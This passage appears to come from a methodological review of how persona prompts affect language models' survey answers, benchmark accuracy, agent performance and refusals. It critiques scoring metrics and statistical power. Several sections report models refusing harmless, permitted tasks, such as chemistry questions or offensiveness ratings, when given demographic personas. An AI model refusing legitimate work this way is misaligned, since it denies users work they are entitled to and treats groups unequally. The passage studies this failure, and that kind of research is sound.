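|---|---|---|
| Model, no profile | 0.758 | 0.638 |
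| Model, man profile | 0.913 | 0.798 |
| Model, woman profile | 0.670 | 0.675 |
| Equal probabilities | 0.775 | 0.850 |
| All eight raters pooled | 0.875 | 0.875 |

The man profile matches the women's answers better than the woman profile does, and assigning equal probabilities to the answer options matches them better still. The woman profile's positive effect means only that it did slightly better than a poor starting point. The man profile matches the men's answers better than the pooled answers do, even though the pooled answers have an unfair advantage because half of them come from the men.

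With only four raters per group, these effects are uncertain. If one of the two women who chose A had chosen B, the effect of the woman profile would have been −0.09. A bootstrap measures this uncertainty by drawing new groups of four from the same four people, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the effect each time. For the women, 95 per cent of the results lie between about −0.55 and +0.57, and 41 per cent are negative. For the men, the 95 per cent range is −0.06 to +0.20. Even these ranges are too narrow, because no draw can include an answer that none of the four people gave.

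### Thin reference groups

Random errors like these largely cancel out over thousands of texts. When Occhipinti and colleagues redrew the raters as well as the models 2,000 times, their average effects hardly changed. But small groups also lower scores systematically, and averaging over more texts doesn't correct this. Suppose a group's answers are spread evenly over five options and a model predicts exactly that. The model scores 1 against a large sample of the group but only 0.60 on average against one member chosen at random, because all its probability has to move to that person's answer. A group with one rater per text will therefore seem worse represented than a group with ten, even if the model predicts both groups' underlying distributions of answers equally well.

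Many of the Black and Asian groups in the data had just one rater per text, so Occhipinti and colleagues repeated their comparisons with one randomly chosen rating per group and text, and averaged the results over 20 draws. If a difference between groups shrinks or disappears under this check, it was at least partly due to the number of raters.

The check makes the groups comparable, but s is still not a good measure of a model's overall accuracy. In the example above, a model that always chose the middle option would average 0.70 against single raters and score higher than the model that was right about the group. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* recommends strictly proper scoring rules for predicted probabilities. Under such a rule, a model gets the best expected score only by giving the true probabilities. One such rule is the Brier score, which codes the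 answer the person gave as 1 and the others as 0, then sums the squared differences between these values and the predicted probabilities. Lower is better, and in the example the correct model averages 0.80 and the middle-option model 1.60. Another is log loss, −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the person's answer.

A perfect score is also unachievable because two samples from the same group of people differ. Ahnert and colleagues estimate the best achievable score by repeatedly drawing a third of the human participants and measuring how well each sample matches the group.

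### Spread-out and middling predictions

As the Reddit comment example shows, a model can score well by giving every option equal probability. On a five-point scale, equal probabilities never score below 0.5 against any group, and they score highest against groups whose members disagree most. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed that this could explain earlier findings about whose views models represent. After they averaged over different option orders, the base models' answers to 25 questions from the American Community Survey were close to uniform. Both base and instruction-tuned models seemed to best represent the groups with the most evenly spread answers. These models dated from 2024 or earlier, and most instruction-tuned models now spread their answers too little.

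A model that tends to answer near the middle of the scale has a similar advantage with groups that rarely give extreme answers. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), a study of values in Europe, also scores a hypothetical model that always answers at the midpoint. This model's alignment scores are above average for these groups, although it contains no information about them. Claude Opus 4.6 and a large Mistral model also tended towards middle answers.

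The check is to score a uniform model and a midpoint model against every group. If they produce the same ranking of groups as the real model, the ranking says little about whose views the model has learned. It also helps to report how spread out the predictions are, for example with normalized entropy, the 0-to-1 scale of spread from the first section:

H = −(p_1 ln p_1 + … + p_K ln p_K) / ln K

A conditioning effect that comes with a large change in H may reflect a change in spread alone.

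Occhipinti and colleagues also use mode accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the model's most likely option is also the group's most common answer. Spreading probability across the options does not by itself raise this score. In base models, personas raised s by 0.014 on average and mode accuracy by 0.032, so spread alone did not explain the improvement. Mode accuracy cannot replace a comparison of distributions because it ignores how divided a group is.

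### The survey average as a baseline

A model can also score high by matching what people in general think. The simplest test is to compare its score with the score from predicting the whole survey's average for every group. da Silva and colleagues illustrate the problem with three invented models of a population with three groups. One gives every group the same answers, one exaggerates the differences between the groups, and one assigns the differences to the wrong groups. All three are almost equally accurate. A persona study that reports a high score without the survey-average baseline has not shown that the model's answers reflect anything specific to the groups.

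*When Synthetic Users Fail* applies the same test to individuals. Its main baseline is a table of the most common answers among people with the same demographics, built from half of the participants and tested on the other half. On the General Social Survey, the table predicted 58.9 per cent of answers correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the four language models, only matched it, while logistic regression, a simple statistical model, reached 62.2 per cent. On the World Values Survey, the table reached 38.8 per cent and the best language model 27.7. To test whether such gaps could be due to chance, the study resamples the participants 500 times. It scores the model and the table on the same people each time, which removes the uncertainty caused by some people being harder to predict than others.

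The survey average can score well on accuracy but misses every difference between groups, so researchers need to measure those differences separately. da Silva and colleagues divide the participants in the World Values Survey into as many as 687 groups by country, survey year, sex, age, education, employment and marital status. They calculate the EMD between every pair of human groups and between every pair of simulated groups, divided by K − 1 as above. They then use two measures:

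- **Adaptability** is the median distance between simulated groups divided by the median distance between human groups. A result below 1 means that the model makes the groups too similar, and a result above 1 means that it exaggerates their differences.
- **Structure** is the rank correlation between the two sets of distances. It is high if the groups that are far apart in the survey are also far apart in the model.

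Their overall score is the cube root of accuracy × adaptability × structure. Before multiplying, they invert any adaptability above 1, so that doubling the differences between groups lowers the score as much as halving them, and set negative correlations to 0. The survey average scores 0 overall because it has no differences between groups. Across 164 combinations of model version, question and answer method, which included Gemma 4 31B and GPT-5.6 Terra, the median was about 0.83 for accuracy and 0.06 for structure. The models were often roughly right about a group's answers but rarely captured which groups resemble each other.

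*When Synthetic Users Fail* measures exaggeration in another way. It calculates η² (eta squared), the variation between groups divided by the total variation in answers, for people and for the model. The difference is its stereotyping index:

Δη² = η²(model) − η²(people)

A positive index means that an attribute such as political leaning predicts answers more strongly in the model than it does in real life.

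### Moral choices as a list of preferences

Some studies compare patterns of choices instead of answers to single questions. In the Moral Machine, a large online experiment, people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. *Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and two older models on 10,000 such dilemmas, with and without personas.

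Nine average marginal component effects (AMCEs) summarize the choices. Each is the average change in the probability of sparing a side when it has one feature rather than its opposite, such as young people instead of old people, while the other features vary at random. AMCEs range from −1 to 1, and 0 means no overall preference. The nine AMCEs cover age, gender, social status, fitness, species, the number of people, obedience to traffic law, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car has to change course.

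The alignment score is the Euclidean distance between the model's nine values m_i and those of the human group h_i, so lower is better:

d = √((m_1 − h_1)² + (m_2 − h_2)² + … + (m_9 − h_9)²)

Kim and colleagues use the same formula to compare two opposed personas, such as a conservative and a progressive one, and call the result the Moral Decision Distance. This measure uses no human answers, so a low value is not necessarily good. In a faithful simulation, the distance between the two personas should be close to the distance between the corresponding human groups.

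Very different errors can produce the same distance. A model that misses the human value by 0.3 on all nine features has a distance of 0.9, as does one that matches eight and misses the ninth by 0.9. The second model may have reversed a preference that people hold strongly, so studies need to report the nine values too. AMCEs are also averages, so a value of 0 can mean that everyone is indifferent or that half the group feels strongly each way.

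GPT-4o has a distance of 0.852 without a persona and 0.707 with an older persona, but Kim and colleagues report only one distance without a persona for each model, not one for each human group. The difference between the two numbers therefore doesn't measure the effect of conditioning on the persona, which would require comparing both sets of answers with the same human group.

### Scoring open text

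Free text has no fixed answer options, so every measure captures only part of it. Marked words, introduced in the previous section, show how one group's texts differ from those of a reference group. They can reveal a stereotype, but some are harmless, and which words are marked depends on the reference group. They also miss any stereotype that appears equally often in both groups' texts.

Low semantic diversity can be a sign of flattening, but high diversity does not prove that a portrayal is realistic, since off-topic replies also raise it.

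The lists of numbers that represent the texts' meanings are called embeddings. For two embeddings u and v, researchers often use the cosine distance:

1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The same formula can compare a persona's texts with texts by real members of the group. Embeddings tend to capture the topic better than the opinion, so texts for and against a policy may have similar embeddings.

These measures can also give conflicting results. Lutz and colleagues trained a classifier that identified the persona with more than 90 per cent accuracy from texts with the identity words removed. White and male personas were the easiest to recognize, although the male personas had the fewest marked words and the most diverse texts.

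A judged win rate is the share of paired comparisons that a source of text wins, usually with ties counting as half. In each comparison, a person or a model reads two texts and picks the one that is better, or more like something a member of the group would write. The win rate can capture tone and plausibility, which word counts miss, but it depends on the judge's idea of the group. If the judge shares the writer's stereotypes, a caricature can win. Model judges may also favor a text because of its position, so each pair needs judging in both orders. A high win rate shows only that one source beat another, and both may be far from what the group would write.

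## Testing accuracy on tasks unrelated to identity

A persona's race or gender should not change the answer to a mathematics question. Because such questions have a correct answer, a researcher needs no human reference group to test this. It is enough to give one model the same questions with different personas and compare its accuracy. For a set of irrelevant personas, the worst-case measure in *Principled Personas* is:

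robustness = lowest value of (accuracy with the persona − accuracy with no persona)

Ideally, a persona irrelevant to the task would not change a model's accuracy. The experiments covered 27 tasks in mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge, and nine open models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. The irrelevant personas stated only a name or a favorite color, but some of them lowered accuracy by almost 30 percentage points. Picking the worst of several personas would produce some drop by chance, but not one that large. The smallest task has 200 questions, so the difference between two scores has a standard error (the typical error from testing on a limited number of questions) of at most 5 points.

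No common stereotype describes how people who like green reason, so a large drop in accuracy with a demographic persona need not come from a stereotype either.

The standard does not cover every attribute. A persona's race, gender, religion or disability gives a model no reason to know less, but *Principled Personas* treats education as relevant, since a model imitating someone with only primary schooling might reasonably know less. Luz de Araujo and Roth tested seven models from 2024 or earlier on MMLU, a widely used collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and found that accuracy rose with the persona's level of education.

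### Large drops in models from 2023

Gupta and colleagues found the best-known violations of this standard when they tested 19 personas based on race, gender, religion, disability and political affiliation. They used about 4,200 questions from 24 datasets, mostly from MMLU, along with programming problems and questions about sports. Their main model was the June 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5.

The model's accuracy was on average 33 per cent lower with the persona of a physically disabled person than with that of an able-bodied person, a significant difference on 23 of the 24 datasets. These are relative drops, so a fall from 60 to 40 per cent correct, or 20 percentage points, counts as a drop of a third. The physically disabled and religious personas both did more than 35 per cent worse than the control persona "Human". On college chemistry, the religious persona did 69 per cent worse.

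Race and gender affected accuracy much less than disability and religion did. The man, woman and Caucasian personas showed no significant overall drop from "Human", and the African persona did significantly worse on only four datasets. With about 4,200 questions, the difference between two overall scores has a standard error of about one point, so the drops for disability and religion are too large to be sampling error.

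Many of the errors were refusals. When assigned the persona of a Trump supporter, for example, the model declined a chemistry question on the grounds that its focus was the president's policies and not science. Refusals made up 58 per cent of the errors for the physically disabled persona and 49 per cent for the religious one, but less than 11 per cent for personas based on politics, race or gender.

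Gupta and colleagues then compared pairs of personas only on questions the model had answered as both. The gaps shrank where refusals had been common, but some remained. On college mathematics, the Trump supporter persona still did 39 per cent worse than the Obama supporter persona. That figure comes from a single run on at most 99 questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

They also tried to remove the bias by adding a sentence to the prompt. Telling the model not to refuse, not to make stereotypical assumptions, or to treat the persona as no less competent than any other human had little or no effect. The last instruction even widened the gap between the atheist and religious personas. Giving the persona relevant expertise did help, such as "a physically disabled historian" for history questions, but this only works if the developer knows the subject in advance.

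Llama 2 70B did significantly worse with 10 of the 12 personas than with "Human", and the November 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5 did significantly worse with all 12. GPT-4 Turbo showed significant differences for only five, and they were small.

The wording of the persona prompts may have caused part of the problem. One prompt included the instruction that responses "should closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona", and another called for "strict accordance with the nature of this identity". Both encourage the model to judge what a disabled or religious person can do. One of the three prompts also produced much larger drops in accuracy than the average across all three. With that prompt, the physically disabled persona's average drop was 53 per cent instead of 40. The experiment shows that a prompt could bring out damaging assumptions in these models, but it doesn't show how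 often a plain "You are a religious person" would do so.

### Small differences in later tests

Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, tested 162 roles, including "mother", "boss" and "lawyer". The revised version of their study uses 2,410 MMLU questions and nine open models from the FLAN-T5, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen 2.5 families. They specified each role only with a sentence such as "You are a lawyer" or "You are talking to a lawyer", using two phrasings of each. No role significantly improved accuracy compared with giving the model no role. Most made no significant difference, and a few lowered it. For two of the Qwen models, with 7 and 72 billion parameters, no role made a significant difference.

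To test gender, the researchers compared 16 matched roles, such as "father" and "mother". Accuracy was slightly higher with masculine roles than with feminine ones, but David Jurgens, one of the researchers, told The Markup (2024) that the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Accuracy was significantly higher with gender-neutral roles than with either, but only two of the 16 roles were neutral, so the result may depend on those two words. Among 65 occupations, the share of men in the job did not predict accuracy.

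When Zheng and colleagues picked the best of 162 roles for each question after seeing the answers, accuracy rose significantly. This would happen even if roles changed the answers at random, because at least one of 162 attempts is likely to be right. When they tried to predict the best role in advance, most of their methods did little better than choosing at random.

Even an expert persona can lower a model's accuracy. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), expert personas reduced MMLU accuracy in all four subject groups, and the shortest persona reduced it least. *Principled Personas* reports better results, with no significant loss in 78 to 100 per cent of tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. If a model scores lower with a demographic persona than with none, the drop may therefore come entirely from having a persona, not from the demographic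 attribute.

*Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) comes closest to a direct test of how a persona's race and gender affect accuracy. It tested four models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on 100 questions from each of 18 MMLU topics. The personas differed in sex, ethnicity or type of migrant. Of 720 comparisons between two personas on one topic, only five showed a significant difference in accuracy, and two of those remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

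At the usual 5 per cent threshold, chance alone could produce up to 36 significant results. There were only five, which suggests that the differences were small and also that the test was insensitive. The McNemar test uses only the questions that the model got right with one persona and wrong with the other. If there are five such questions out of 100, the result cannot be significant even if all five favor the same persona, because this happens by chance in 6.25 per cent of cases.

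Combining all 1,800 questions across topics gives a more sensitive comparison. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 66.8 per cent correctly with both the female and the male persona, and the totals differed by one question. GPT-4o mini answered 70.2 per cent correctly with the female persona and 69.8 per cent with the male one, a difference of seven questions. Single topics would have given a different impression, since Claude 3.5 Haiku got 26 mathematics questions right with the female persona and 20 with the male one, while GPT-4o mini got 56 physics questions right with the female persona and 61 with the male one.

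### Grading and salary advice

In the same study's second experiment, the user claimed to be male or female, gave an answer to an MMLU question and asked whether it was correct. In every case with a significant difference, the model accepted the answer more often when the user claimed to be female, including some cases in which all the answers were wrong.

In the third experiment, the user asked what salary to request for a job as a specialist in Denver, Colorado. The prompts covered five fields and two levels of seniority, and each model answered each prompt 30 times. Of 400 comparisons between two identities, 111 (27.8 per cent) were statistically significant, whereas chance alone would produce about 20. The count ranged from 21 out of 100 for GPT-4o mini to 34 out of 100 for Mixtral 8x22B. Women often received substantially lower figures than men, and refugees mostly received lower figures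 than expatriates.

The researchers also combined the attributes with the highest average salaries into one persona and those with the lowest into another. The "male Asian expatriate" received significantly higher salary recommendations than the "female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 comparisons. These cases are deliberately extreme, and few users would describe themselves this way in one message.

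The MMLU prompts gave the model a persona, whereas the grading and salary prompts contained cues to the user's identity, so the salary gaps do not show that the MMLU test missed a bias. The salary test could also detect smaller differences because it repeated each prompt 30 times. But it used only one wording, and repeating that wording cannot show whether the gaps would appear with another. Given how much explicit statements of identity exaggerated group differences in the tests by Weeber and colleagues, the salary gaps might well be smaller with a subtler cue.

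### Three measures of instability

Differences between the prompts may explain part of the conflict between the early and later results. In *Persona Non Grata*, Guerra-Solano and Li (2026) measured how much persona test results depend on prompt wording and temperature. They gave 41 personas about 5,000 questions on topics from history and mathematics to social situations. They repeated the test in 48 settings, combining four wordings of the persona prompt, four wordings of the task and three temperatures. Two of the persona wordings came from Gupta and colleagues and one from Zheng and colleagues.

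The first measure, accuracy instability, is the average difference in a persona's accuracy across all pairs of settings. If a persona scores 70, 66 and 62 per cent in three settings, the differences are 4, 4 and 8 points, which average 5.3. Guerra-Solano and Li calculate this for each persona and average the results.

Ranking instability measures how much the order of the personas changes. In each setting, they rank the personas by accuracy. They then calculate how much each persona's rank varies across settings, giving more weight to settings in which the personas' scores are further apart:

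ranking instability = (average weighted standard deviation of a persona's rank) × (average standard deviation of the personas' accuracies)

The second factor keeps the value low when all personas score nearly the same, since changes in rank then mean little. But this makes a low value ambiguous, because it can mean either that the ranking is stable or that the personas' scores barely differ.

Question instability measures how much the set of questions a persona gets right changes between settings. Of the questions the persona answers correctly in at least one setting, it is 1 minus the fraction answered correctly in every setting, again averaged over personas. Suppose a persona answers four questions, getting the first three right in one setting and the last three right in another. Its accuracy is 75 per cent both times, so its accuracy instability is zero. It got only two of the four questions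 right both times, so its question instability is 50 per cent.

The table shows the results for the five models. Lower values mean more stable results.

| Model | Mean accuracy (%) | Accuracy instability (points) | Ranking instability | Question instability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 35.1 | 3.7 | 18.8 | 99.96 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.3 | 3.0 | 5.8 | 78.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 43.7 | 6.6 | 14.3 | 98.6 |
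| Qwen 2.5 7B | 67.8 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 57.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 73.7 | 1.6 | 4.8 | 52.8 |

Larger models were generally more stable, except for Qwen 2.5 14B, whose accuracy and rankings varied slightly more than those of the 7B version. Guerra-Solano and Li suggest that the larger model benefits more from prompts that ask it to explain its reasoning, which widens the gap between settings with and without such prompts.

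The figures for question instability overstate the problem, because a single failure in 48 settings is enough to remove a question from the shared set. The value therefore rises with the number of settings. For Qwen 2.5 14B, it was 32.1 per cent with 12 settings and 52.8 per cent with all 48. A model that mostly guesses will come close to 100 per cent whatever its persona, and Llama 3.2 1B is probably such a model. Formatting errors also raise the figures for the smallest models. Qwen 2.5 1.5B gave unreadable answers to 18.9 per cent of the questions, and these counted as wrong.

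The wording of the task had more influence than the temperature or the wording of the persona prompt. The type of persona made little difference to stability. Of the persona wordings, the one that gave only the persona's name was the most stable, and the two from Gupta and colleagues were the least stable.

### What instability means for claims about an identity

Unstable accuracy alone does not rule out a lasting gap between two identities, because a change of wording could raise or lower every persona's score by the same amount. Guerra-Solano and Li therefore compared the persona rankings in one stable and one unstable setting. The best and worst personas differed between the two, so researchers who used different settings could have named different identities as the worst at the test.

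The unstable ranking fits the null results of the later studies. With about 5,000 questions, each score has a standard error of roughly 0.7 points. If identity has little effect and the 41 personas have almost the same underlying accuracy, errors of this size will change their order each time, and some persona will always come last.

But some rankings are more stable. Luz de Araujo and Roth compared 162 personas with 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant", which show how much the results vary when only the wording changes. In every model and dataset, scores varied more across the personas than across the paraphrases. On MMLU, the man and woman personas did better than the nonbinary and transgender ones, and this order was fairly consistent across the seven models. The size of the differences depended heavily on the model. Averaged over three datasets, the gap between the best and worst of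 all the personas was 20.8 points in GPT-3.5 and 4.6 in GPT-4. The study used only one wording for each persona, so the order may differ with other prompts.

A claim that one identity does worse therefore needs to hold across several prompt wordings and, ideally, several models. The drop for the physically disabled persona in ChatGPT-3.5 mostly meets this standard, since it appeared on nearly every dataset and was far larger than the instability in the table. A gap of one or two points between racial or gender personas, measured with one prompt, does not meet it.

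### Agents

Errors may matter more when a model acts as an agent, because one bad step can ruin the rest of a task. Cao, Sun and Yue (2025), in *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents*, tested GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B with 23 personas: three genders, six races or regions of origin, six religions and eight professions. Across five benchmarks, the agents carried out household tasks in a simulated home (ALFWorld), bought products to meet a customer's wishes (WebShop), played a card game, ran commands in an operating system's shell, and queried databases.

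The largest drop was in the card game, where DeepSeek-V3 scored 71.2 without a persona and 45.0 as someone from Africa, a loss of 26.2 points. Its score fell by 23.4 points with the Asian persona and 22.7 with the Christian one. For Qwen3-235B, the White persona had the lowest score among the races and origins, 23.8 points below the model without a persona. Changes in shell and database tasks were mostly between 2 and 5 per cent.

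Cao and colleagues think some of these results reflect stereotypes. In ALFWorld, GPT-4o mini did worse than normal with a male persona and better with a female one, which they link to beliefs about men's competence at housework. They do not report significance tests or repeated runs, but the scores allow a rough check.

### Checking the agent results

Every ALFWorld score in their table of races and origins is an even number, which suggests that the benchmark had 50 tasks, each worth 2 points. If a model succeeds at a share p of n tasks, the standard error of its score is:

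√(p(1 − p) / n)

GPT-4o mini succeeded at 52 per cent of the tasks without a persona, so the standard error over 50 tasks is √(0.52 × 0.48 / 50), or about 7 percentage points. By the same reasoning, the shell scores are consistent with 144 tasks and the database scores with 300.

This error shows how much a score might change with a different set of tasks. But all the personas had the same tasks, so a paired test is more appropriate. Like the McNemar test above, it counts only the tasks that changed from success to failure or the reverse. If two personas' scores differ by d tasks, the evidence for a difference is strongest when exactly d tasks changed, all in the same direction. The p-value in that case is 2 × (1/2)^d, so the true p-value cannot be lower.

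The table applies this to the largest change from the unconditioned model among the six races and origins.

| Benchmark | Probable number of tasks | Largest change (points) | Change in tasks | Lowest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 50 | 6.0 | 3 | 0.25 |
| Shell | 144 | 6.3 | 9 | 0.004 |
| Database | 300 | 2.7 | 8 | 0.008 |

These p-values still need a correction for the number of comparisons. With 23 personas, five benchmarks and three models, there are 345 comparisons with the unconditioned model. If personas had no effect at all, about 17 of the p-values would still fall below 0.05. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, here to 0.05/345, or about 0.00014. For a p-value below that, two scores must differ by at least 14 tasks, or 28 points in ALFWorld. None of the changes in the table is close to that size. The largest ALFWorld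 shift for any persona was about 14 per cent, which is at most seven tasks.

The difference between the male and female personas that suggests a stereotype about housework is not statistically significant, even without any correction. Based on the percentages that Cao and colleagues report, GPT-4o mini completed about 23 of the 50 tasks with the male persona, 26 with no persona, 28 with the female persona and 29 with the nonbinary one. The male and female personas differ by five tasks, so the p-value is at least 0.0625. The difference may be real, but 50 tasks are too few to show it.

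The card game is harder to judge because the scores do not show how many games each persona played. If each game counts as a win or a loss, the 26.2-point drop would be only 1.7 standard errors with 20 games per persona, but it would pass the corrected threshold with about 95. Qwen3-235B's 23.8-point drop would pass with about 120 games. GPT-4o mini's largest drop among the races and origins, 19.1 points with the persona from America, would pass with about 163. These three differences are worth testing again with repeated runs.

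The most consistent pattern in the card game is a lower score with a persona than without one, across races and origins. This holds for 17 of the 18 scores. On average, the six personas lowered the score by 11 points in GPT-4o mini, 12 in DeepSeek-V3 and 14 in Qwen3-235B. Each persona prompt was a short exchange in which the user assigned the role and the assistant agreed. The baseline left out this exchange, so the exchange itself may have lowered the scores. The same pattern could also arise if the three baseline runs happened to score high, since all six personas share one baseline. A control persona with the same exchange, and several runs of the baseline, would help to separate these explanations.

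The lowest-scoring identity also differs between models. Among the races and origins, it was the person from America in GPT-4o mini, the person from Africa in DeepSeek-V3 and the White person in Qwen3-235B. In DeepSeek-V3, the Black persona scored 65.6, about 20 points more than the persona from Africa. If these differences are real, they do not follow one stereotype shared by all three models.

### A procedure for new tests

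The following steps would avoid most of these problems.

1. Write several paraphrases of the persona prompt and use the same ones for every persona, including a control persona and a few personas with irrelevant details. Vary the wording of the task as well, since it can matter more than the wording of the persona. If a demographic persona's score lies within the range of the control paraphrases, the test has not shown an effect of identity.

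2. Run each prompt several times. A temperature of zero does not make this unnecessary, because Gupta and colleagues still saw some variation between runs. For agents, repeat the baseline as often as the personas. Count refusals and unreadable answers separately from wrong ones, since they have different causes.

3. Compare personas question by question. With one answer per question, use a McNemar test on all topics together. With several answers, average them for each question first, and then use a bootstrap that resamples the questions. Treating ten answers to one question as ten separate questions would make the result look more certain than it is.

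4. Choose the comparisons before looking at the results, and correct for their number. Ten planned comparisons need a Bonferroni threshold of 0.005. Picking the best and worst of 41 personas afterwards amounts to making all 820 possible comparisons between them.

5. Use enough questions to detect the difference of interest. If a change of persona alters whether the model is right on 10 per cent of the questions, about 2,000 questions give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of 2 points in a single comparison. With ten comparisons and a Bonferroni correction, the number rises to about 3,300.

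## Measuring refusals, harmful text and emotional tone

Deciding whether a reply is a refusal, an insult or a cold response takes judgment, unlike checking a mathematics answer against a key. Because these studies produce thousands of replies, researchers usually leave that judgment to a program. A persona changes the vocabulary and style of a reply, which can mislead the program. A gap in safety scores between two personas may therefore come from the program's errors.

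### Detecting refusals

The easiest way to measure refusals is to search for typical phrases. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, a study of 15 demographic personas, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) count a reply as a refusal if it begins with "sorry", "I cannot", "it is not appropriate", "no," or a similar phrase. This catches standard chatbot refusals, but it also counts in-character answers such as "I cannot forgive him" and misses refusals in unusual words, such as a persona calling the subject unfit for polite company. A second model acting as a judge can handle such cases better, although it may mistake an evasive in-character answer for a refusal, or the reverse.

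These errors matter most when they affect some personas more than others. Suppose two personas each refuse 5 per cent of requests and the detector catches every refusal. If it also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the first persona's answers and 6 per cent of the second's as refusals, the measured rates are about 6 and 11 per cent. Researchers need to read a sample of replies from each persona to find such errors, because a check of the pooled replies could miss them.

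### False refusals on harmless tasks

A false refusal is a refusal of a safe request. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues tested 16 instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, all with 32 billion parameters or fewer and none newer than Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, how polite a text is and how offensive it is. The prompts assigned the models personas that varied in gender, race, religion or disability. Each model received about 127,000 prompts, each combining a text with a randomly drawn persona and one of nine wordings.

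With personas, the average false refusal rate was 14.68 per cent for offensiveness, 5.64 per cent for politeness and 1.37 per cent for the sentence task. The offensiveness average is high largely because two Llama 2 models from 2023 refused 77 and 87 per cent of the time. The median model refused only about 2 per cent of the time.

The table shows offensiveness results for five models in which personas clearly raised the rate. The rates without a persona are calculated from the differences the study reports.

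| Model | Refusals with a persona (%) | Refusals without a persona (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 87.4 | 75.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.5 | 9.4 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 17.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 13.2 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.8 | 0.0 |

Averaged over all 16 models, these five increases account for 3.8 of the 14.68 percentage points. Llama 2 13B contributes more, 4.7 points, through refusals that happen without any persona.

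The Black persona had the highest average rate across models, at 14.7 per cent, followed by the White persona at 12.3 per cent. The transgender and Muslim personas came next at about 8 per cent, while the man, woman, atheist and able-bodied personas were all between 4 and 5 per cent. The high rate for the White persona suggests that some models react to any mention of Black or White people next to a sensitive text.

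The researchers measured how much knowing the model, task, persona or wording changes the predicted chance of a refusal. The model mattered most, followed by the task, the persona and the wording. In a logistic regression, which estimates each factor's effect on the odds of a refusal, replacing the atheist persona with the Black one multiplied the odds by about 14. Replacing the sentence task with the offensiveness task multiplied them by about 64, and replacing Llama 3.2 1B with Llama 2 13B multiplied them by more than 500. The ranking depends on which models were tested. Without Llama 2, the choice of model would probably matter much less.

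The prompts asked, for example, whether a Black person would classify a text as offensive or not offensive, rather than telling the model to adopt a persona. A model that declines to speak for all Black people may be avoiding a stereotype, so it is debatable whether every such refusal is false. A direct answer to the question could also begin with "No," which the phrase search would count as a refusal.

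Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 32B were counted as refusing 40 and 52 per cent of the time, respectively, on the one-third of prompts that left them free to explain themselves. They hardly ever refused when the prompt demanded only a label. Either the models decline when they have room to do so, or the search mistakes some of their explanations for refusals. The study had no human check that could settle this.

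### Refusals in an abortion survey

Sharma, Mampally and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Coherence*, gave six models a 20-item questionnaire about the stigma that women feel after an abortion. They wrote 627 personas to match, one attribute at a time, the age, race, education, religion and reproductive history of the 627 American women in the original survey. Each model answered three times per persona. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, never refused, but Llama 3.1 8B refused at least once for 107 personas. The table shows the groups with the highest and lowest refusal rates.

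| Attribute | Highest refusal rate | Lowest refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Race or ethnicity | "Other", 75.0% | White, 8.1% |
| Education | Less than high school, 61.2% | Some college, 4.2% |
| Age | 15 to 18, 60.0% | 19 to 24, 6.6% |
| Religiosity | Very religious, 42.6% | Somewhat religious, 7.8% |

These rates count a persona as refused if the model declined in any of the three runs. Overall, 17.1 per cent of personas were refused by this measure, while the model declined 9.1 per cent of individual requests. It declined all three times for only 17 personas.

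The age and education groups also overlap. Sharma and colleagues gave no college degrees to personas aged 15 to 18 and "some college" to at most seven of them, so at least 28 of the 35 youngest had a high-school education or less. Some refusals explicitly mentioned a minor, so age may explain part of the gap between education groups. The 75 per cent for "Other" is even harder to interpret because the template inserted the survey category into "You are a {race} woman". These prompts would have read "You are a Other woman", which describes no actual ethnic group.

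### How selective refusal biases the remaining sample

If refusals are unrelated to the answers, they only make the sample smaller. Otherwise they bias the average. Let r be the probability that a persona answers and y the answer it would give. The expected error in the average is then approximately:

bias = Cov(r, y) / (average of r)

If the personas most likely to answer tend to have low values of y, the covariance Cov(r, y) is negative and the average comes out too low.

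Suppose a researcher used only the 246 White personas and the 40 in the "Other" category, and dropped all those that refused at least once. This would leave 226 White personas and 10 others, and the "Other" share would fall from 14 to 4 per cent. If 30 per cent of the White personas and 60 per cent of the others would say yes to some question, the correct average would be 34.2 per cent, but the average among the remaining personas would be 31.3 per cent.

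Weighting can restore the original shares but can't correct the answers within a group, because it assumes that the 10 remaining personas resemble the 30 that dropped out. Here they probably don't, since the model also refused teenagers and very religious women more often. It is more cautious to calculate the range of possible results. If 6 of the 10 say yes, the true share among all 40 could be from 15 per cent, if all the missing answers are no, to 90 per cent, if they are all yes.

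Sharma and colleagues avoided most of this problem by keeping every persona with at least one complete questionnaire and averaging its valid runs. They lost only the 17 personas that the model always refused. Their approach still assumes that the answers missing from the refused runs would have resembled those in the valid runs.

### Comparing refusal gaps with chance

In 2024, Luz de Araujo and Roth used their 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant" as control personas to judge whether refusal gaps were larger than normal variation. They compared the standard deviation of refusal rates among the controls with that within each of 12 categories, such as race or religion. They counted a category as unequal if its refusal rates varied more than those of the controls.

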